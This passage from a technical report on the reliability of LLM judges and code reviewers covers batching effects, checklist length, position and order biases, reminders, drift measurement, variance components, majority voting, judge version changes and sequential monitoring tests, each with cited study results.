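Other researchers recommend batching. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues, who found that most current models could label 25 to 100 texts per prompt, cutting token costs by over 80% and losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. Xie and Alanwar also cite Hida and colleagues (2026), who found that between 1% and 27% of decisions changed when studies were screened for systematic reviews in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. Both findings can be true, because many decisions can change while overall accuracy changes only slightly.

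Batching can even improve results. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro to score how well passages answered a search query. The next table shows GPT-4o's results for legal searches with 90 passages each. The measure, NDCG@10, is 100% when the ten best passages are at the top in the right order.

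| Method | One score per passage | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 44.9% | 46.8% |
| Random batches of 30 | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| All 90 in one prompt, shuffled | 29.0% | 45.1% |

A single score from a batch was no better than a score for a passage judged alone. Batching helped only after averaging 15 scores from different batches. An identical prompt tends to produce the same mistakes each time, but a new arrangement produces different ones, so they partly cancel out in the average. Averaging 15 scores from the same batches in the same order gave 47.1%. Shuffling the passages within those batches raised this to 50.6%, and drawing new batches each time added 0.7 points.

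This improvement depends on verdicts changing with the surrounding passages, since otherwise averaging over arrangements would add nothing beyond repeated calls. Korikov and colleagues also found that position mattered when all 90 passages were in one prompt. The models could barely distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the prompt. All three models are old by now, so the batch size at which this happens has probably changed.

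Whether batching is acceptable depends on what the verdicts are for. Someone ranking passages can average over shuffled batches. Someone estimating what share of a million comments is harmful may not care if individual verdicts change as long as the overall share stays the same, but with Gemma-4 the share changed. Individual changes matter more in grading, where a student's answer can go from correct to partially correct.

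The verdict a model gives when it reviews an item alone isn't always right. Xie and Alanwar compared these single-item verdicts with the majority verdict across fifteen batches. Where the two differed, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Their results therefore show that batching makes decisions depend on something arbitrary, not that it makes them wrong more often.

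None of these batch experiments used code, and the files in a forty-file diff can depend on each other, unlike a batch of unrelated comments. In the web shop, input from file 2 may reach the database in file 35, so the verdict on file 35 should depend on file 2. Full separability would therefore be the wrong goal. The reviewer needs to see the other files' code, but it doesn't have the same need to see its own fifteen earlier "pass" verdicts on check 3.

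## Does a long checklist lose items?

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as a list grows, but nearly all the evidence comes from writing tasks. Only a few studies have tested LLM judges with many criteria in one prompt. The judges usually did somewhat worse than when they were given one criterion at a time, and the drop was largest for small models.

### How small misses add up

Suppose a reviewer has a 98% chance of applying each check, independently of the others. It then has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of applying every check on a ten-item list, and a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) on a thirty-item list.

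| Chance of applying each check | All 10 | All 12 | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 89% | 74% |
| 98% | 82% | 78% | 55% |
| 95% | 60% | 54% | 21% |
| 90% | 35% | 28% | 4% |

A study that counts only perfect answers will find a steep decline as the checklist grows, even if the reviewer applies each item as reliably as before. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answer was free of violations. But if a model followed each rule 95% of the time, however many rules it had, only 1.7% of its answers would be perfect at 80 rules.

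Real lists show both effects. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions about the form of a text. According to Kutomanov, GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time and all ten 21% of the time. If it had still followed each instruction 94% of the time, it would have followed all ten about 54% of the time. The rest of the drop occurred because GPT-4o followed each instruction only 85% of the time when there were ten.

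A reviewer that randomly skipped 2% of the 480 combinations of check and file in the web shop review would miss about ten, scattered over different checks and files. The chance that it would miss all four late violations of check 3 is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, so random omissions can't plausibly explain why none of the four were reported.

### Longer lists in writing tasks

The most controlled measurement is Kutomanov's October 2026 study of GPT-4o mini, which put the model's capacity at 37 or 38 word-replacement rules. It covers 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests. Because the text has no meaning and each rule affects only its own words, a new rule doesn't make the others harder to follow. The capacity also depended on how often the model had to use the rules, falling to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

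These figures use a threshold of 95% correct replacements, so a model can meet it and still get some wrong. If a text used each of 37 rules once and errors were independent, a model at that threshold would get all 37 right only 15% of the time.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, went up to much longer lists with its IFScale benchmark. Twenty models wrote business reports that had to contain between 10 and 500 given words. The best model included 68% of the words at 500. Kutomanov describes three patterns of decline that the researchers found:

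- o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost much of their accuracy early on.

All of these models are at least a year old, but twelve instructions is near the bottom of the tested range. A list of that length should not by itself cause a strong model to miss items if each one is as simple as including a word.

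Some checklist items are harder than others. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o's success rate on single instructions ranged from 62% for writing an exact number of characters to 100% for including a title. A longer list may therefore do worse simply because it contains more hard items. If nine checks work 99% of the time and a tenth works 62% of the time, the reviewer applies all ten correctly in 57% of cases, and the tenth check causes almost all of the failures.

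Instructions from real applications are closer to a review prompt. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, average 1,723 words and about 11.9 requirements. Kutomanov reports that even the best models fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. A model that followed each of twelve requirements 90% of the time would do about as badly, so the models may still have handled individual requirements fairly well. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions, but it did not vary the number of requirements while keeping everything else the same.

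Reviewers may lose fewer items than writers, because a writer has to satisfy every instruction in the same text, and the instructions can conflict. In Harada and colleagues' coding tasks, as Kutomanov recounts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. A reviewer can look for dangerous queries and missing tests in the same file without one search preventing the other.

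### Do instructions conflict, or are there too many?

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tried to measure how much of the decline comes from conflicts between instructions. They attached two to ten instructions to each of 538 writing requests, after ruling out direct contradictions. Five open models wrote the answers, and ordinary programs checked them. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest model, followed 56% and 39%.

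The researchers suspected "soft conflicts" between instructions, such as having to write 300 words without repeating any. They tested the instructions in pairs, counted how often the model failed at least one of the two, and calculated a conflict score for every list. The average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two instructions to 2.03 for lists of ten, which they think partly explains the decline.

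Most of that rise comes from the formula, which adds up the failures over all ordered pairs of instructions and divides by the number of instructions, k. There are k(k − 1) such pairs, so the score grows in proportion to k − 1 even if every pair fails equally often. At a constant failure rate, a score of 0.24 for two instructions would become 2.16 for ten, slightly more than the researchers found.

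The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict between instructions. If Llama followed each of two instructions 88% of the time, independently, it would fail at least one 23% of the time, close to the reported 24%. Some instructions certainly conflict, but these averages don't show that conflict causes much of the decline.

### Are the items in the middle lost?

An instruction's position made no consistent difference in these tests. Elder and colleagues compared all ten positions, and the models generally followed instructions in the middle about as often as the first and last ones. This is evidence that the "lost in the middle" pattern seen in long documents does not extend to short checklists.

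Longer lists gave a different result in IFScale. With few instructions, models broke those in the first and last thirds of the list about equally often. With 150 to 200 instructions, they broke the late ones noticeably more often, and with the most instructions the two rates were about equal again. The two studies' results are compatible because Elder and colleagues tested no more than ten instructions.

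Models may also differ in which end of the list they handle better. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to use between 3 and 20 given words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B used the early words more often, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B favoured the late ones. Moving the most important check to the top is therefore a reasonable guess but not a general remedy, and none of these studies tested a model as a reviewer.

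### Reminders

LLMs can also follow even a single instruction less often when the rest of the task gets harder. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second task to writing prompts that contained a formatting instruction, such as using only capital letters or ending with an exact phrase. Programs checked whether the answers followed the instruction. Mittal reports that compliance fell by 2–21%, but the paper's detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points.

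The next table gives some of these results, plus results for a version of the prompt that put the formatting instruction under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions.

| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompt alone | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| With one maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| With five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
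| Five maths problems, with reminder | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

With the reminder, compliance was between 90% and 100% for every added task. But the version with the reminder also dropped the original assignment, often an essay, and kept only its formatting instruction, whereas the ordinary prompt added the new task to the full assignment. When the added task was a trivia question, the models wrote an average of 248 tokens with the reminder, compared with 558 for the ordinary prompt. Having less to write may have helped as much as the reminder did, and it could explain why compliance was often higher than for the writing prompt alone.

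In a follow-up experiment that isolates the reminder better, Mittal combined one, two, three or five formatting instructions with up to three maths problems, each time with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every instruction by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In individual conditions, its effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. Each condition had only ten prompts, so these extremes may be noise, but the averages give little reason to expect a general reminder to prevent missed items on a long checklist.

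Repeating the requirements in full may work better than a general reminder. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), which Kutomanov summarises, Epstein and colleagues gave models up to six formatting requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share of requirements the models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The repetition puts their text next to the answer instead of leaving it far back in the context.

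The type of instruction also mattered in Mittal's tests. When one maths problem was added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while all three models still followed a ban on certain words. Each type had only six prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban with every word it writes, but has to retain the instruction about a closing phrase until the end.

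Check 3 also contains a ban, but it restricts what the developer may write. The reviewer has to search for violations, so Check 3 probably doesn't have the advantage that bans had in this experiment. All of these tests measured the form of a model's own answers. Nobody appears to have measured whether a reminder helps a reviewer find more faults.

### The order of criteria and scores

The order of a rubric can change a judge's scores even when the judge answers every item. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off for the Qwen3.5 models.

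In one part of the study, the judges chose from five scores, 1 to 5, each with a description. The researchers listed the scores in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that chose only by the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for every position.

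In the other part, the judges scored six criteria for stories or four for summaries in one answer, and the researchers varied the order of the criteria. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. For example, Qwen3.5 9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest gap between two positions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, from the same model on the summaries.

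This bias stays roughly the same as long as the order is fixed, so it doesn't count as drift, but it can still affect decisions. Xu and colleagues ranked four competing answers per prompt, first with one standard order of the score descriptions and then with an average over ten orders. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the data. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since a single order produces whole-number scores and an average produces fractions.

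Telling the judges to ignore the order of the descriptions made almost no difference. Averaging over several orders helped more. Using three orders improved agreement with human scores 70% as much as using ten, while repeating one order ten times improved it only 8% as much. Shuffling the criteria significantly improved agreement in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, so removing the bias doesn't always make a judge agree more with people.

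### One criterion per call

Making a separate call for each criterion prevents the model from skipping one, because ordinary software goes through the list and the model answers one question at a time, though it can still answer wrongly. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for LLM judges, the default prompts each cover one criterion. In *CoCA* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models, the judge assesses all criteria in one call, with output limited to 4,096 tokens.

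Some evidence suggests that judges overlook violations when they check many requirements. Kutomanov reports that on Harada and colleagues' texts with ten instructions, a judge model considered 65.7% of the answers fully compliant, while the programs found that 21.3% were. The judge must therefore have passed at least 56% of the answers that contained a violation. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B check answers against the whole list in one call, and 73% of its verdicts were correct. With ten instructions, always saying that Llama's own answers had followed every one would have been right 66% of the time. Neither result shows whether checking each instruction in a separate call would have been more accurate.

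*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly. Its judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric. Putting all criteria into one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and lowered agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight.

The smaller judge became more lenient, passing more criteria at every position in the rubric, with the largest increases near the beginning and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. This leniency would be easy to overlook because the judge still returns a complete list of verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against a vote among three larger models, not against human judgments.

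The *RubricEval* results also favoured separate calls, but results for newer models are less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with separate calls and with the whole rubric at once, on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of an item and a criterion. It treats separate calls as the main method, partly to avoid halo, but the choice made little difference to how the judges compared with Jev, whose verdicts stayed fixed. The LLM judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 3 of 27 with the whole rubric.

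The small difference is weak evidence about long checklists, because the checklists tested were short. Checking each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests, so the average item had about five criteria, less than half as many as the web shop's list.

Separate calls required more requests but cost only 1.82 times as much as the whole-rubric run for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because the service relaying the requests charged a larger markup on the whole-rubric run. At DeepSeek's own prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

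These ratios would be higher for long items. A team checking k criteria pays for k verdicts either way, but with separate calls it also pays for the item k times instead of once. If the item has L tokens and writing one verdict costs as much as reading v tokens, separate calls cost k(L + v)/(L + kv) times as much as one call. With twelve criteria and verdicts that each cost as much as 1,800 input tokens, separate calls cost 1.25 times as much for a 500-token answer and about nine times as much for a 60,000-token diff. The difference would be smaller with providers that charge less for repeated input.

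## How can drift be told apart from random variation?

A change in a reviewer's verdicts counts as drift only if it is larger than the differences between repeated identical calls. Changing the model version clearly causes larger shifts than that, up to 13% of the scale in an August 2026 audit of essay raters. But repeated calls can't show whether a reviewer is right, because it can give the same wrong score every time.

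### A test procedure

Suppose the web shop's team wants to know whether its reviewer really misses more violations of check 3 late in a diff. It could find out in five steps:

1. Plant a known violation in one file, and keep the rest of the diff, the instructions, the model version and the settings fixed.
2. Send exactly the same input at least ten times, each time in a fresh context, and record how often the reviewer reports the violation.
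3. Change one factor, such as the file's position in the diff, and make the same number of calls.
4. Repeat this with many different violations, and with harmless edits that the reviewer should not report.
5. Check whether verdicts differ more between the two conditions than between identical calls.

The same steps work for other suspected causes:

| Suspected cause | First condition | Second condition |
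|---|---|---|
| Position | The file comes third | The same file comes 38th |
| Order of items | A batch in one order | The same batch in another order |
| History | The file in a fresh context | The same file after fifteen earlier verdicts |
| Date | A reference set today | The same set next month |

Except when testing the effect of the date, the team should alternate between the two conditions. If it made all the "early" calls first and the provider replaced the model halfway through, any change caused by the new model would look like an effect of position.

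The baseline in step 2 is easy to get wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the answers in random order. The flip rates of 13% to 14% therefore mix random variation with any effect of order. That effect may be considerable, since 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position bias.

A single call per item and condition gives no baseline for random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes three calls for this reason. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

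### Recall by position and excess flips

For planted errors, the simplest measure is recall by position:

R(p) = calls that report the error at position p ÷ all calls with an error at position p

The difference between R(early) and R(late) estimates the drift. The team can check how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the labels "early" and "late" among the calls for each error and recalculating the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If the observed difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

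Small differences take many calls to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 32 calls per position give an 80% chance of distinguishing a proportion of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.90 with the same chance takes about 690 calls per position. The calls should cover many different errors, because a hundred calls about one query provide little evidence about other queries.

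The excess flip rate is a second measure, which also works when nobody knows the right verdict. It is the share of verdicts that differ between the two conditions, minus the share that differ between identical calls. If a reviewer flags an item with probability p in one condition and q in the other, the rates are:

- between conditions: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- between identical calls, averaged over both conditions: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
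- excess: (p − q)².

Suppose an LLM reviewer passes the same item with probability 0.6 at one position in a review and 0.9 at another. Its verdicts will differ 42% of the time between the two positions, but identical calls at the same position will also differ 33% of the time on average. Position therefore adds only 9 percentage points of disagreement, and someone who didn't measure the disagreement between identical calls would attribute nearly five times as many flips to position as it causes.

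The excess flip rate depends on the square of the change in recall, so small drifts barely affect it. If recall drops by 5 points for every error, the excess flip rate is a quarter of a point. But it can reveal drifts in opposite directions. If half the errors become 30 points easier to find and the other half 30 points harder, average recall stays the same while the excess flip rate is 9 points.

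Papers also define flip rates differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts the share of calls that disagree with the majority. For an item flagged in 90% of calls, that share is 10%, while two randomly chosen calls disagree 18% of the time.

Researchers used planted errors to test LLM judges before using such errors to study drift. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 changes to answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, such as changing a date or a unit. Of these, 516 were harmless and should not have affected the score. The five judges, all now old, missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Sometimes a judge identified the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

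Those failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but the harmless changes are still a useful control, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error. The study did not test the same error at different positions, so it measured blind spots rather than drift. Tests with planted errors also can't measure how often a reviewer misses kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

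### Variance components and intraclass correlation

When the verdicts are scores, the team can divide their variation by source. The score for item i under condition c in call r is:

X(i, c, r) = μ + a(i) + b(c) + d(i, c) + e(i, c, r)

Here μ is the overall average, and the other terms each have a variance, called a variance component:

- V(item), from a, is how much the items really differ in the judge's scores.
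- V(shift), from b, is drift that affects all items equally.
- V(mixed), from d, is drift that affects some items more than others.
- V(noise), from e, is the variation between identical calls.

The average variance among repeated calls on the same item in the same condition estimates V(noise). With only one call per item in each condition, V(mixed) and V(noise) can't be separated. Specialists in educational measurement call this approach generalizability theory, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and LLM raters of a Chinese language exam.

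An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from the items. It has two common versions:

ICC for consistency = V(item) ÷ [V(item) + V(mixed) + V(noise)]

ICC for agreement = V(item) ÷ [V(item) + V(shift) + V(mixed) + V(noise)]

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the consistency ICC to test whether judges rank responses alike, and the agreement ICC to test whether they also use the scale alike. Suppose Reviewer B takes two points off every file in the second half of a review, and the files' quality has a variance of 4. The 2-point difference between a file's early and late scores adds a variance of 2, so the agreement ICC is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. The consistency ICC is 1, because a constant shift doesn't affect it.

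Both versions also depend on which items the team picks. For a judge with a noise variance of 1 and no drift, the ICC is 0.9 if the essays' true scores have a variance of 9, but 0.5 if they have a variance of 1.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently a checklist's items rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

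Zhu recommends also reporting the judge's error rate in each direction. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. These rates measure the judge's errors directly, but calculating them requires knowing the correct verdicts.

Repeated calls with one prompt also can't show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

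### Why voting doesn't remove drift

A team that finds its reviewer unreliable might run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a reviewer that favours recent material finds an error with probability 0.6 when it is early in the input and 0.9 when it is late. A majority of five independent calls finds the error if at least three calls do. For an early error, the chance is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

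For a late error, it is 0.99. Both have improved, but the gap between them is about 0.31, compared with 0.30 for a single call. The next table adds an error that is harder to find, a larger vote, and a rule that accepts anything at least one call reports.

| Chance in one call | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | At least 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
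| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 25 calls, the gap between early and late narrows to 0.15. But if the reviewer found early errors only 30% of the time, majority voting would make it miss more of them. Accepting every report from any of five calls nearly closes the gap but produces more false alarms. A false alarm that appears in 10% of single calls would appear in 41% of reviews combined this way, compared with 1% under a majority vote of five.

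The table assumes that every early error has the same chance of being found. A recall of 0.6 could also mean that the reviewer always finds 60% of the errors and never finds the rest. In that case, identical calls always give the same result, so combining them doesn't help.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 calls, though that larger majority may itself be wrong.

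### The August 2026 audit of essay raters

The most thorough study of these distinctions is Sunkavalli's audit, which treats LLM judges as examiners. Besides the 977 Brazilian essays, it includes 1,400 English ones, each scored by two trained people. The twelve judges scored every essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 has no English scores because its provider withdrew access during the study. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses in advance. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

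Severity means how high or low a judge scores on average compared with people. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters differed by at most 1%. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but their standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair.

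When the rubric was reworded, the ranking of the judges from lenient to severe stayed mostly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Severity also varied with essay quality, which can't be corrected by adding the same number of points to every score. The judges were harsher towards better essays on two of the four English sets, showed no such pattern on one, and were harsher towards weaker essays on the other.

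It is unclear whether the judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for essay quality and the judge's severity. In the planned comparison, halo was 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for trained people, but this compared Brazilian essays with English ones. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the person with the higher value of the two. On one set of essays, the judges' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two people's values were 0.36 and 0.47.

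Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the halo measured for the same people changed depending on which other raters were included in the analysis. In a later test with six cheaper judges, scoring each quality in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

The variance components for the Brazilian essays show how little of the variation repeated calls could remove:

| Source of variation | Share |
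|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% |
| Constant differences between judges | 16.7% |
| Disagreements between judges about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Disagreements between judges about particular topics | 1.0% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

Sunkavalli measures the stability of a score averaged over k calls with φ(k) = V(essay) ÷ [V(essay) + V(repeat)/k]. Using the average values of V(essay) (13,716) and V(repeat) (1,877), φ is 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. Nine of the twelve judges reached a φ of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two.

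But φ counts only the differences between repeated calls as error. If differences between judges also count, the same components give 0.59 for one call and no more than 0.64 for any number of calls. Averaging therefore made the scores stable but not accurate. The best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of the four English sets, and almost twice as large on another.

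*CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise attributes over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores, in its default set-up, to constant differences between judges.

The audit compared separate scoring calls, so it can't show whether a judge changes its standards during a long review. It also limited each judge to 100 tokens of output, so the results may not apply to judges that explain their reasoning before they give a score.

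### When a new version replaces the judge

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Average score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | Better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | Worse |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | Slightly worse |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Better |
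| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Unclear |

To rule out chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly swapped the old and new scores of randomly chosen essays. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the largest shifts these swaps produced. The real shifts went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so a team can't assume newer judges are stricter. All the models ran on one hosting platform, whose software may have caused part of the shifts.

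Sunkavalli had expected agreement with people to stay the same while severity changed, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. A team that monitored only agreement might notice a large change, but it couldn't tell whether the judge had become more lenient or more severe, or by how much.

Scores on a reference set show both drift and random variation. In Sunkavalli's version, the old and new judges score the same 20 essays, and a paired t-test compares their scores. The test divides the average difference between the two scores by its standard error, s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of essays. It detected four of the five shifts, each in at least 86% of simulated draws, with false alarms in 4% to 6%.

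With 20 essays, the test missed the 19-point shift too often. At s = 47, the smallest value in the study, the standard error was 10.5 points, so the shift was less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error was 4.7 points, and the simulated detection rate rose to 99%. The monitor wasn't part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli tested it by sampling from existing scores.

If the reference set has human scores, it can also be used to correct the judge. Subtracting the average error, estimated from 100 essays, lowered the whole panel's typical error from 191 to 160 points. Ten essays were enough for most of this gain. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite initially failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Correction reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of all essays then passed despite failing human scores.

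The average can miss the most important change, however. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of open-weight models score proposals for machine-learning research. They used 48 reference proposals, half of them picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and a larger pool of other proposals. The shifts are in standard deviations:

| Replacement | Shift on the reference set | Shift on the pool | Change in the top 30% of the pool |
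|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its average suggests only that it was somewhat lenient. With its scores, 59% of the previous selection changed, not much less than the 70% expected from choosing 30% of the proposals at random. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences in its scores, and on a code-review task it still distinguished good work from bad.

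Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a reference set from the team's own field. The team first checks whether the scores have bunched together, and if they have, it should not use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than random variation explains, the team needs to rescore old items. If all scores have merely moved up or down, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing part of the data, though the rule also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models.

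In the Gemma result, the shift on the pool was only about a third as large as on the reference set, and may be zero. Reference sets of clearly good and clearly flawed items can therefore overstate how much a change affects ordinary ones.

A newer version isn't necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges. Zhang and Yang report that only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy.

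### A test that stays valid under continuous checking

A provider may replace a model without telling anyone, so a team may want to check the model against its reference set continuously. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because false alarms accumulate. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and after fourteen independent tests at least one false alarm is more likely than not.

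Li's solution in *Who Drifted* resembles a series of bets against the claim that the judge has stayed the same. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores a random item from a human-scored reference set. The test calculates the gap g between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and compares it with the average gap at the start, g₀. The stake begins at 1, and each new gap multiplies it by

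1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier results. As long as the judge stays the same, g equals g₀ on average, so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. If the judge becomes stricter, g falls and the stake tends to grow. A second bet with the sign reversed grows if the judge becomes more lenient.

Under Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair bet that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/β of ever reaching β, however long the betting continues. The team runs ten bets, one for each of two directions in each of five scored qualities. If an alarm requires a stake of 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%. The team can check the result after every score without increasing that chance.

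Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is 1, and a stricter judge lowers every gap to 0.45. Each reference item then multiplies the stake by 1.05, and the alarm sounds after 95 items. If the judge re-scores one reference item for every five ordinary ones, about 475 ordinary items pass before the alarm. Random variation makes the stake grow less regularly.

Li tested the method on chat replies and summaries, using 200 reference items and 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. After the first 300 items, either the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, or its prompt became stricter. The comparison includes a repeated test on a rolling window, which Li calls the industry default. It also includes Page–Hinkley, a 1954 method that first needs data from an unchanged judge. Each cell gives the result for chat replies, then for summaries.

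| Test | False alarms without a change | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's sequential test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling window | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

Elsewhere Li reports that the test detected the new model in all 60 chat streams. The 97% figure probably leaves out two alarms that came before the change. Detection was slow, with a median delay of about 500 items for chat replies and 555 for summaries. Detection also depended on how many reference items the team used and how often it re-scored them. With only 50 reference items, re-scored once every 20 items, the test detected the new model in 7% of streams.

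A second test of the same kind monitors the product's scores. If both tests raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge unless the product's alarm came much earlier. After the switch to the stricter prompt, the rule with its widest margin correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 chat streams and all 120 summary streams. (The abstract gives 240 of 240 for summaries, but the detailed results contain only 120.) The product had also become worse in half of these streams, but the rule can't attribute a change to both the judge and the product.

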